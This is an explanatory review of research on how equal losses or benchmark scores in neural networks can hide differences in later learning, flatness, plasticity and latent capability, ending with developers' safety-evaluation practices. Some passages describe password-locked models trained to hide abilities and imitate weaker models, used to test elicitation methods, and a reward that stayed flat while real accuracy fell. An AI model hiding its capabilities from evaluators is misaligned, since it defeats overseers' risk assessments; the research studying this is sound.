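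The difficulty is that trained networks usually have plenty of spare neurons. The theorem guarantees matches only for as large a share of a layer's neurons as the task requires. In a further walk, Huang and colleagues cut one of their memory networks from 64 neurons to 11 without losing accuracy. If a task needs only 11 of 64 neurons, the guaranteed share is just 17%. (The theorem covers other types of neuron, so this is only an illustration.)

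Huang and colleagues also steered their image classifier toward a larger one. The average similarity between the two rose from 0.78 to 0.96, while the smaller network kept 96% of its predictions on the images that constrained the walk. This result and the walks in the other direction are good evidence that the task does not determine how similar two trained networks are, so the convergence that Huh and colleagues observed must depend partly on which solutions training tends to find.

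### Which solutions ordinary training finds

Ordinary training does reach some of the alternatives. Zhong and colleagues obtained both Clock and Pizza networks without steering training toward either, and small changes to a network's width or the strength of one of its components could switch the result from one to the other. Some networks used several versions of a method at once. Studies of mode connectivity also start from separate training runs that ended with different weights.

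In the memory task, undirected walks ended about as far from the anchor in internal activity and dynamics as independently trained networks are from one another. Only the steered walks went far beyond that. This suggests that very unusual networks exist close to ordinary ones, but that training and random movement rarely reach them.

These unusual regions are stable, however. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the ends of steered walks in the memory task, the networks stayed near those endpoints for 8,000 steps and did not move back toward the original network. If something did push a network into an unusual region, further training on the same task might leave it there.

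Why training avoids such regions is less clear. Huang and colleagues suspect a bias in the training algorithm. Wilson doubts that the algorithm matters so much for how well networks handle new examples, because even drawing random weights until the loss is low can give competitive results. He thinks good solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. That could also explain why undirected walks in the memory task stayed within the usual range, since a random walk is most likely to end up in the kind of region that takes up the most space.

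In tests on image classifiers, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks had a larger share of flat directions and that harder tasks reduced this share. Larger networks may therefore have larger plateaus, with more possible solutions, even as the solutions that training finds become more alike.

A trained network's weights stay fixed until someone changes them, so the network does not drift. A developer who retrains it from new random weights gets another point on roughly the same plateau, without moving there gradually from the old one. Further training and compression are closer to drift because they start from the existing weights.

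## Equal scores and unequal later learning in trained networks

After pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, developers usually fine-tune a language model and often compress it before using it. When they choose among pretrained models by loss or benchmark score, they assume that the best model before these changes will also be the best afterwards. This assumption is unsafe if networks with the same score can differ in what they learn next.

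### The same loss, different results later

Testing this properly requires networks with equal losses, preferably the lowest possible, so that none can reduce its loss further. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, solved this by generating artificial text. Their networks had to predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Even a perfect predictor has some loss on this task, because several words may fit. For example, if only two words fit and they are equally likely, the lowest possible loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

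The researchers knew the rules that generated the text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. It was 3.196 for sentences from a random grammar, 3.758 for sentences from a chain of hidden states, and 1.865 for text from the language model OPT. They then produced networks with losses close to these values by training for longer after the loss had levelled off, by using larger networks, or by adding an objective designed to make a network bad at later tasks without raising its loss.

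Next, they gave the networks new tasks, such as identifying the hidden grammatical category at a certain place in a sentence. In many of these tests they froze the network and trained only a new output layer, called a linear probe, so the result depends on how easily a simple layer can extract the answer from the network's internal activity. The table shows results for the random grammar.

| Network | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
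|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical network whose internal description of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities for the hidden word. It has the best possible loss but does worst on both tasks, so the small differences in loss can't explain the results. The ordinary network must have represented something about the sentences that was not easy to read from its predictions alone.

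Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text. Training beyond the point where the loss levelled off kept improving accuracy on later tasks, although a developer who watched only the loss would have seen no reason to continue.

### Flatter solutions did better

Liu and colleagues found that the networks that did better on later tasks were also in flatter parts of the loss surface. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvature over all the weights. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to every weight raises the loss on average by about ½s² times the trace. The trace was 8.0 for an ordinary network and 19.3 for one trained to transfer badly, so with s = 0.1 the loss would rise by about 0.04 in the first and 0.10 in the second. Flatness is close to mutational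 robustness in biology, since both describe how well a system withstands small random changes.

In progressively larger networks trained on the random grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy on a later task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. These are correlations, and something else could cause both flatness and good transfer. But Liu and colleagues proved a direct connection for one very simple language. Its sentences consist of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network must predict a hidden bracket. One solution uses two neurons to count how many more brackets there are of one kind than of the other. Another uses many random neurons whose outputs happen to add up to the right answer. Both predict the hidden bracket perfectly, but the counting solution is the flattest, and it also learns to count the imbalance in arbitrary strings of brackets.

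The main limitation is that real training does not reach the best possible loss. Liu and colleagues say that reaching it on real large-scale data would take too much computing power. They also drew most of the later tasks from the same artificial text as the pretraining, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks on unfamiliar material.

### Training noise has a preferred direction

On a level plateau, the gradient is zero only when averaged over all the training examples. Training usually estimates it from a small random batch, and since even the best predictions are often wrong, each batch still moves the weights.

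These pushes don't cancel out completely. The network with two weights described earlier, whose output is a × b × input, shows why. Suppose the desired output is the input plus random noise, so that any pair of weights with a × b = 1 is as good as possible. A training step on one example changes a by some multiple m of b, and changes b by the same multiple of a. The new difference between their squares is

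(a + mb)² − (b + ma)² = (a² − b²)(1 − m²).

Because m² is never negative, each small step brings the two weights closer to equal size, whether the noise makes m positive or negative. If the input and the noise both have variance 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the difference between a² and b² halves about every 7,000 steps. The total curvature is a² + b², which is smallest when the weights are equal in size, so the network moves toward the flattest point on its plateau.

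In this example, the movement only rescales the weights. In larger networks, moving along a plateau can change the internals, and Liu and colleagues proved that noise moves these networks toward flatter places too. At the best possible loss, the gradient noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. The weights then move along the plateau in the direction that reduces the total curvature fastest. The number of steps this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number.

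The theorem assumes plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate and a network that has already reached the best loss. The experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The trace still kept falling after the loss had levelled off, on both the random grammar and the hidden-state text.

A large evolving population also gathers at robust genotypes, as van Nimwegen and colleagues showed, but a single random walker spends equal time everywhere on its neutral network. Unlike that walker, a single neural network moves in a preferred direction. Hidden change during training may therefore be more predictable than genetic drift, and repeated training runs may all change in the same way.

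### When more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

On real text, further pretraining can have the opposite effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its benchmark scores kept improving as pretraining continued from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But after the researchers fine-tuned both versions to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

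The scores already differed before fine-tuning, so this is not deceptive flatness in the strict sense. It is closer to Lenski's *E. coli*, where the clones that were fitter at generation 500 later lost. The researchers did not find the effect in models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from one training run whose learning rate changed over time, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning them at a fixed learning rate. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task.

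A simple linear model shows how learning more can make a network more fragile. Suppose the network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If we then add noise with standard deviation γ to the network's weights, which form two d × d tables, having that feature adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss. Learning the feature therefore lowers the loss with noise only if σ exceeds 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5, so learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss without noise by 0.09 but raises the loss with noise by 0.06.

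Liu and colleagues found that longer training made networks flatter, while Springer and colleagues found that it made them more sensitive. Springer and colleagues explain that the results do not contradict each other because pretraining on web text rarely converges. A model that is still learning keeps acquiring new features that later changes can damage. Once it has nothing left to learn, further training only pushes it toward flatter regions.

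### Matching the scores of real models

Later work compared models with more similar scores. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a training method that favours flat regions, where the model still works well after a small change to its weights. At each step, the method moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

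The researchers fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on five datasets and measured forgetting as the increase in pretraining loss. They compared models that started with the same pretraining loss and performed equally well on the new task after fine-tuning. The models from flatter regions of the loss landscape consistently forgot less.

This is because forgetting is roughly half the squared distance the weights move, multiplied by the curvature in the direction of movement. By this formula, halving the curvature halves the forgetting, and moving twice as far quadruples it. The formula usually overestimated forgetting in real fine-tuning, but the flatter models did have less curvature in the direction fine-tuning moved them.

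Watts and colleagues also tested the method late in the pretraining of a model with a billion weights. The ordinary version averaged 43.2 on a set of benchmarks and the flatter version 42.9. After fine-tuning, the flatter version had lost 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on a set of instructions, though it had no advantage on a music dataset. It also lost 40% less when the weights were stored with fewer digits. A developer choosing by benchmark scores would have had almost no reason to prefer either version, and would probably have chosen the ordinary one, which was more fragile.

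*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models performed on new tasks rather than how much they forgot. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and developers usually set its strength to 0.1. The researchers varied this strength during pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety.

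| Model | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best for reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 and 1 billion weights | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion, pretrained seven times as long | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best after fine-tuning. The researchers tried only a few strengths, so the best values are approximate, but the difference was always in the same direction.

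Flatness may predict what a model keeps better than it predicts what the model learns. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models after fine-tuning. At a fixed loss, flatter models tended to follow general instructions better (a correlation of 0.19), but sharper ones tended to score higher on the task they had just learned (0.34). Both correlations were fairly weak. Flatness and instruction following were much more strongly correlated, at 0.71, across eight models made with two training algorithms, but that result is only borderline statistically significant because the sample is so small. Liu and colleagues' finding that flat solutions transfer better may therefore not extend to every kind of later learning.

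### Losing the ability to learn

Networks can also learn more slowly after very long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting because a network can keep all its old abilities and still be worse at learning new ones.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this by training models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeating the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the original never learned Vietnamese. This is similar to restarting evolution from Lenski's frozen samples.

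Training on other languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese, especially the larger ones, but eventually all the models got worse at learning it. A model with 5 million weights began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million after the seventh. The researchers estimate that the decline begins after 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83 blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights outside the model's vocabulary table. Doubling P therefore means the model can train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, which roughly matches Springer and colleagues' results, but this is an extrapolation from models with at most 314 million weights.

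Three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined eventually, so switching languages was not the only cause. The changes were often small, however. The 314-million-weight model, for example, improved by just over 1.5% before declining. The measure was also the average loss over all of the training on Vietnamese, so a model that started with a higher loss would do worse even if it learned just as quickly.

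Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for an internal warning sign by measuring the average size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive neurons, and how widely the models spread their attention across a text. None of these reliably tracked the decline. In the 106-million-weight model, for example, the average size of the weights fell for 12 cycles after the decline had begun. Training a copy on something new revealed a loss that these simpler measurements did not show.

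### Progress before the score moves

A steady score can also hide progress on the task itself. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the answers to those pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

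Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had finally learned, which was a version of the Clock with the numbers placed around five circles. They could then look for traces of it earlier in training, using two measurements:

- They kept only the parts of the output that came from the five circles. The loss on unseen sums then began to fall well before the ordinary test loss did.
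- They removed those same parts and measured the loss on the memorised sums. This loss rose during the plateau, because the network was relying less on memory and more on the circles.

The circuit formed gradually, with little sign of it in the ordinary test scores, because the memorised answers still pushed the output for unseen sums toward wrong answers. Accuracy has a threshold, so it rose only once the circuit was strong enough and the memorised part had faded.

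The movement was again not random, because weight decay favours solutions with smaller weights, and the circuit needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate sums. The network was therefore still improving on its full training objective, which included the penalty for large weights, while its test accuracy stayed level. The two measurements would have shown this, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after they had understood the finished circuit. A developer training a network on an unfamiliar task would not know which parts of the output to keep.

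Reinforcement learning on language models provides a more practical case. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each question, a program checks the answers, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that the reward curve lagged behind the model's real capability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, and warns against stopping a run because its reward has been flat for ten steps.

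The lag of 50 to 100 steps comes only from Verma's own runs, and it depends on what counts as real capability. To measure it, Verma shifts the training reward curve against accuracy on separate test questions and finds the delay at which the two curves agree best. This compares one score with another, and two curves that both mostly rise will agree fairly well at many delays. The range is therefore better treated as a practical rule for similar runs than as a measurement of how long capabilities stay hidden.

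Verma makes a more useful distinction between two kinds of flat reward. In this kind of training, a model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question, so it learns nothing from a question if every attempt gets the same reward. Suppose two models both solve 50% of attempts. One always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every question. With eight attempts per question, the first model has nothing to learn from. The second gets the same result on all eight attempts for fewer than 1% of questions, so it can learn from nearly all of them. The models have the same average reward but very different prospects for further learning, and counting the questions with mixed results would reveal the difference.

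Verma also recommends watching the entropy of the model's choices, which measures how varied they are, because entropy tends to change before the reward does. A separate test can show when a reward has stopped measuring the right thing. In one run, a search agent's reward held at 0.50 while the share of questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Does the size of the plateau matter?

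In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) tested a version of the idea that larger plateaus help neural networks adapt, and found almost no effect. One reason to expect an effect is that RNA shapes with larger neutral networks border on more new shapes.

The experiment adapted a 2025 model by García-Galindo and Ahnert, in which RNA evolves in an environment that keeps switching. "Plasticity" there means that one genotype does well in both environments or adapts quickly when they switch. According to Skriloff, four factors controlled plasticity: the size of the neutral set, the difference between the two targets, the time between switches and the mutation rate.

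Skriloff replaced the RNA with a small neural network and the environments with two sets of yes/no answers to the same 128 inputs. Training alternated between the two sets. Skriloff drew random weights and counted how often they produced each set of answers, to estimate how much of the space of weights gave that set. The experiment included ten runs for each of 27 pairs of answer sets at each of 36 combinations of learning rate and switching time, for a total of 9,720 runs.

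The share of answers on which the two sets disagreed explained 94% of the variation in how close the network came to mastering both. It also explained about half of the variation in how much the network forgot after each switch, and much of the rest was due to the learning rate and switching time. The size of the neutral set explained at most 0.03% of either.

Skriloff suggests that this is because a single training run occupies only one point on a plateau, while an evolving population occupies many. A larger plateau gives a population more places from which to find something new, but a single network can search only near its own point. If this is right, plateau size should matter more when researchers train many networks together or add a lot of noise. Skriloff has not tested this.

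The design of the experiment may also explain much of the result. If two answer sets disagree about an input, no network can match both, and the best compromise is to give each answer a probability of 50%. Skriloff proves that when the sets disagree on a share r of inputs, the distance from mastering both is at least √2(1 − 2^(−r)). In the experiment r ranged from about 0.02 to 0.98, so this minimum ranged from 0.015 to 0.70. That range is wide enough to leave little variation for other factors to explain.

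The neutral sets also differed in size by a factor of only about 36. In the complete list of RNA sequences described earlier, the most common tenth of shapes had on average about 120 times as many sequences as the rest, and individual shapes differed by more than that. The main runs used all 128 inputs at every step, so they lacked the batch noise that moves a network along its plateau.

The result is good evidence against assuming that a larger plateau makes a single network more adaptable, at least in small networks with conflicting tasks. Skriloff compared plateaus of different sizes, while Liu and colleagues compared networks at different places with nearly the same loss, so the two results don't contradict each other. A single network's place on the plateau may matter much more than the plateau's size.

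## Tests that look past a steady score

When two models have the same benchmark score, the simplest way for a developer to choose between them is to test both on something new. The developer can also make small random changes to the models' weights, train the models further, or measure what happens inside them.

| Test | What it can reveal | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks or conditions | Latent capabilities | Permission to ask the model questions | Thinking of the right test and writing it |
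| Neighbourhood test | Abilities that a small random change brings out | The weights | One benchmark run for every altered copy |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that training brings out or adds | The weights or a training service, plus examples | At least one training run per ability |
| Internal measures | Differences in how models process text | The models' internal activity | Little computing, but much work to learn what the numbers mean |

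Testing on new tasks and comparing two models' answers question by question require the least access. But both methods reveal only what a model does under conditions the tester has thought of. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes an extreme case. Researchers trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. A tester without the password could ask a thousand new questions and still underestimate such a model. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought out the hidden abilities.

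In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used models of this kind to compare methods of bringing out abilities. Because they had hidden the abilities themselves, they could tell when a method missed one, which nobody would know with an ordinary model.

### Adding noise to a language model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) ran a neighbourhood test on language models, scoring many slightly altered copies much as Kumawat and colleagues scored mutants of their digital organisms. Gan and Isola made each copy by adding to every weight a random number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. They tested hundreds of copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion weights.

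Their main measure is solution density, the chance that random noise raises a model's score by at least a set margin m. If θ stands for the weights, ε for the noise and s for the score, then

density(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m.

For example, if 30 of 1,000 altered copies score at least five points higher than the original, the density at a five-point margin is about 3%.

Density rose steadily with model size at every margin tested. At a margin of zero, which counts every copy that at least matches the original, it rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

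The figures for a margin of zero are weaker evidence of evolvability than they look, because the models chose their words partly at random in these measurements. Even if the noise had no effect, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by luck. Much of the rise may therefore show only that larger models tolerate noise better, which is mutational robustness, not evolvability. The rise at larger margins is better evidence that improvements lie nearby, although luck contributes there too.

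Gan and Isola also report that the altered copies tend to be specialists, better at one task and worse at others. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. This score was higher for larger models.

However, luck alone would also give a value near 1, because a copy that is lucky in chemistry is no more likely than any other to be lucky in programming. If gains on one task generally came with losses on the others, the value would be above 1, up to 7/6 for seven tasks. Retesting the best copies on new questions would separate real specialists from copies that were only lucky.

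A smaller experiment suggests that varied training leaves useful variants of a network nearby. Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves, then added noise to copies of their weights and tested the copies on a straight line. Some copies of the networks trained on several kinds of curve continued the line well, but no copies of the untrained networks did. Networks trained only on straight lines already did the task almost perfectly, and noise had little effect on their performance. This resembles the result for digital organisms, where a history of varied demands also left useful variants nearby.

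Gan and Isola conclude from this that pretraining loss can be nearly level around a model (a flat minimum) while the score on each separate task rises in some directions and falls in others. This can happen because the loss is an average over many kinds of text.

### How much of the gain is new ability?

Gan and Isola turned their test into a training method. They score 5,000 noisy copies of a model on 200 examples, keep the best 50, and answer each new question by a vote among those 50. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on Countdown from 64.8% to 85.0%, and it often matched standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computing. The copies must generate a million answers before the voting starts, but they can all run at once.

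About three-fifths of a 3-billion-weight model's gain on GSM8K came from better formatting. Gan and Isola compared the original model's answer to each question with the vote's answer. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but written it in a form that the automatic checker rejected. On another 12.3%, it had the wrong number and the vote corrected it.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, confirmed the gains but found that they don't require changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token a number, and normally a higher number makes the token more likely. For each "copy" of the model, the researchers added a fixed set of random amounts to these numbers, which gave the copy a lasting preference for some tokens over others. They then selected and voted as before. With equal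 budgets and the original procedure, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did better in three of the other six.

Voting explains much of the improvement. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3% on its own and 74.7% with voting among selected copies with noisy weights. Voting among random answers from the unchanged model gave 77.7%. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose random answers were less reliable.

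Dufour and colleagues also retested the supposed experts. On Countdown, the best single copy scored 11 points higher than the original on the questions used to select it, but only 2.4 points higher on new ones. On another set of new questions, the top copies averaged 69.7% and randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%.

We would expect a gap like this from picking the best of many noisy scores. On 200 questions, a model that gets 67% right has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If 1,000 copies were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would still score about 11 points above the average. Real copies share many of their errors, so the luckiest would have a smaller lead, but one still too large to ignore.

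The reply changes what a developer can learn from a neighbourhood test. If nudging the output of an unchanged model brings the same improvement, the model already had the ability, and the noise revealed a latent capability rather than latent potential. But Dufour and colleagues did not test language models above 7 billion weights, and Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. Larger models may have useful neighbours whose improvements cannot be reproduced by changing the output.

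### The comparison that is still needed

Gan and Isola's experiment would not show that models with equal scores can differ, even if every nearby expert were real, because their models have very different scores. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights gets about 40% of GSM8K right, and the one with 3 billion gets about 80%.

A better test would start with two models of the same size whose scores are equivalent within a margin chosen in advance, such as the ordinary and flatter billion-weight models from Watts and colleagues' study. The tester would add noise to copies of both models and count how many improve on a new task by a set amount. The noise should be proportional to each weight, so that rescaled neurons don't distort the comparison. Some copies should have no noise in their weights, to show how often copies improve by that amount through luck alone, and others should have noise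 only in their output. The tester should then use new questions to retest every copy that improved by the set amount.

If 3% of one model's copies really improve and 6% of the other's do, the tester needs about 750 copies of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finally, the tester would fine-tune both originals on the new task. If the model with more improved copies also learned faster, and this held across many pairs of models, the neighbourhood test would have predicted a difference that the original scores did not show.

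### Did training reveal the ability or add it?

Fine-tuning searches more powerfully than adding random noise does, and it can find improvements that would not appear in any practical number of randomly altered copies. But success is ambiguous, because the model may have had the ability all along or may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model's score before training cannot show whether an ability is latent or absent, since the two can look the same. They propose measuring how much the model had to absorb from the training examples. Before the model trains on each example, it predicts the answer, and the tester records how surprising the correct answer was, in bits. (The surprise is one bit if the model gave the correct answer a probability of one half,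 and two bits if it gave it one quarter.) The excess description length is the sum of these bits minus the total expected for the finished model on the same number of new examples.

Suppose two models start at chance on yes/no questions, a loss of one bit per answer, and both have improved to 0.1 bits per answer after 1,000 examples. The first model got there after only ten examples, so its total loss is 109 bits, 10 on the first ten examples and 99 on the other 990. A loss of 0.1 bits on every example would have totaled 100 bits, so its excess is 9 bits. The second improved at a constant rate over all 1,000 examples, so its total loss is about 550 bits and its excess is about 450. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model probably needed only a hint about what to do, while the second had much more to learn.

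*Bits That Count* tested this idea on several families of language models, using tasks that included arithmetic, reading and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

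The number of weights that training has to change can provide similar evidence. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Ten numbers can hold very little knowledge of chemistry, so if changing ten weights is enough to make a model answer chemistry questions well, the knowledge was probably already in the model.

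All of these amounts depend on the training method and the kind of feedback, as well as on the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues show that excess description length varies with the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate can make an ability look harder to learn than it is. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) cites a result that training on rewards needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer adjustable numbers than training on worked examples. A developer comparing two models should therefore train both the same way.

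Formatting also complicates this, because a model may improve quickly at first only by learning to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12". Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. Even then, no natural line separates revealing an ability from teaching it. Fine-tuning may show a model how to combine two skills it already has, which is partly revealing and partly teaching. For a developer worried about misuse, the amount of data and training required may matter more than this distinction, because it indicates how easily someone else could produce the ability.

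### Predicting abilities before they appear

Fine-tuning can also show differences between models that all score at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which language models seem to make no progress until their pretraining loss falls below some threshold. They used saved versions of the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion weights.

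After fine-tuning on a task, models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss, that is, earlier in their development. More fine-tuning data moved the threshold further. The researchers fitted a curve to this movement:

threshold = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Following the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

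They fitted the curve using only the 3-billion-weight models, which were at or near chance on all four benchmarks, and checked it against the larger ones. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the most advanced of the small models to test how early they could have made a successful prediction. On two benchmarks, including GSM8K, they needed only models trained with about a quarter of the computing required to reach the threshold, and on the other two, about half.

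The method therefore detects differences in capability that a steady score hides when a task is too hard. But pretraining loss already separated most of these models. In the first OpenLLaMA series, models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did about equally well after fine-tuning, whereas larger models did better among Liu and colleagues' networks on artificial text.

In a second experiment, which is closer to the matched comparison, Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training data. Pretraining losses on different data are not comparable, so the researchers measured both series' loss on the same separate collection of web text. The 3-billion-weight models in both series still scored at chance on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. By fine-tuning these models, they correctly predicted that the second series would start to improve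 on MMLU at a higher loss on that text. Models with the same chance-level score and similar loss can differ in how close they are to gaining an ability, depending on their training data.

Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability already present or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have brought. For forecasting, this matters less than whether the curve keeps predicting accurately. They tested the curve on fairly simple benchmarks and on related models that differed mainly in size and training data.

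### Does the inside of a model predict its behaviour?

Measuring internal structure would take less work than fine-tuning a model on every ability of interest. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) propose three measures that need only about 100 ordinary prompts and no correct answers. One is the model's uncertainty about the next token, at the prompt length where it is least uncertain. The other two measure how widely the model's internal activity spreads over the directions available to it.

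One of these, the participation ratio, is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, then divided by the number of directions. If activity varies equally in four directions, the ratio is 1. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is about 0.27, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. The third measure, effective rank, is similar but gives more weight to minor directions.

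Chakraborty and colleagues profiled eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activity was much more concentrated. The researchers take this to mean that the two models use different strategies. These measurements alone don't establish that, because Huang and colleagues' image classifier kept giving nearly the same answers while its internal activity changed drastically.

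The evidence that these measures predict behaviour is weak. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote two tests to match them, one on resolving ambiguous sentences and one on continuing patterns of symbols. Models with lower uncertainty did better on the ambiguity test, with a correlation of −0.79. But that test had only 20 different items, each used five times, and the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 depending on the prompt lengths used to measure uncertainty.

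They also tried TruthfulQA, a benchmark they had not designed, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Lower uncertainty again correlated with better results (−0.80). Larger models tend to be less uncertain, however, so a developer could have made much of the same prediction from the number of weights. Once the researchers controlled for size, the correlation shrank to −0.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

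The study also compared only eight models. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the usual level, so the study would miss most moderate relationships. None of the comparisons involved further training, so they provide no evidence about latent potential. For now, the three numbers mainly show that models differ.

Other internal measures have worked better. Nanda and colleagues detected progress during a plateau, but only in a network they already understood. The curvature that Watts and colleagues linked to forgetting can be measured without understanding the network, but measuring it is close to running a neighbourhood test.

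### When developers test again

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when they will test models for dangerous abilities. Early versions tied new tests mostly to "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. In December 2023, OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all since changed their early rules.

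Under Anthropic's rules of October 2024, a steady score could exempt a model from a full assessment. The company first ran automated tests in risky areas, and carried out a full assessment if a model had improved by as much as expected from four times the computing power. A model whose scores stayed level would not meet this condition, however much it had changed inside. But a full assessment was also due after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of bringing out abilities, and a company officer could order one sooner. The time limit is a sensible precaution against deceptive flatness because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change in the score.

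Developers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contrasts two common approaches: prompting a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning a model for a particular dangerous task. Developers can use the same helpful-only model for many evaluations, while fine-tuning takes separate work for each task. Prompting can bring out latent capabilities, but it cannot show what a model would learn from a few hundred new examples. This limitation matters most when a company releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because others can then do that training.

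OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed both those decisions among the changes that could make an earlier evaluation out of date. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models that August, the company fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking, then tested it.
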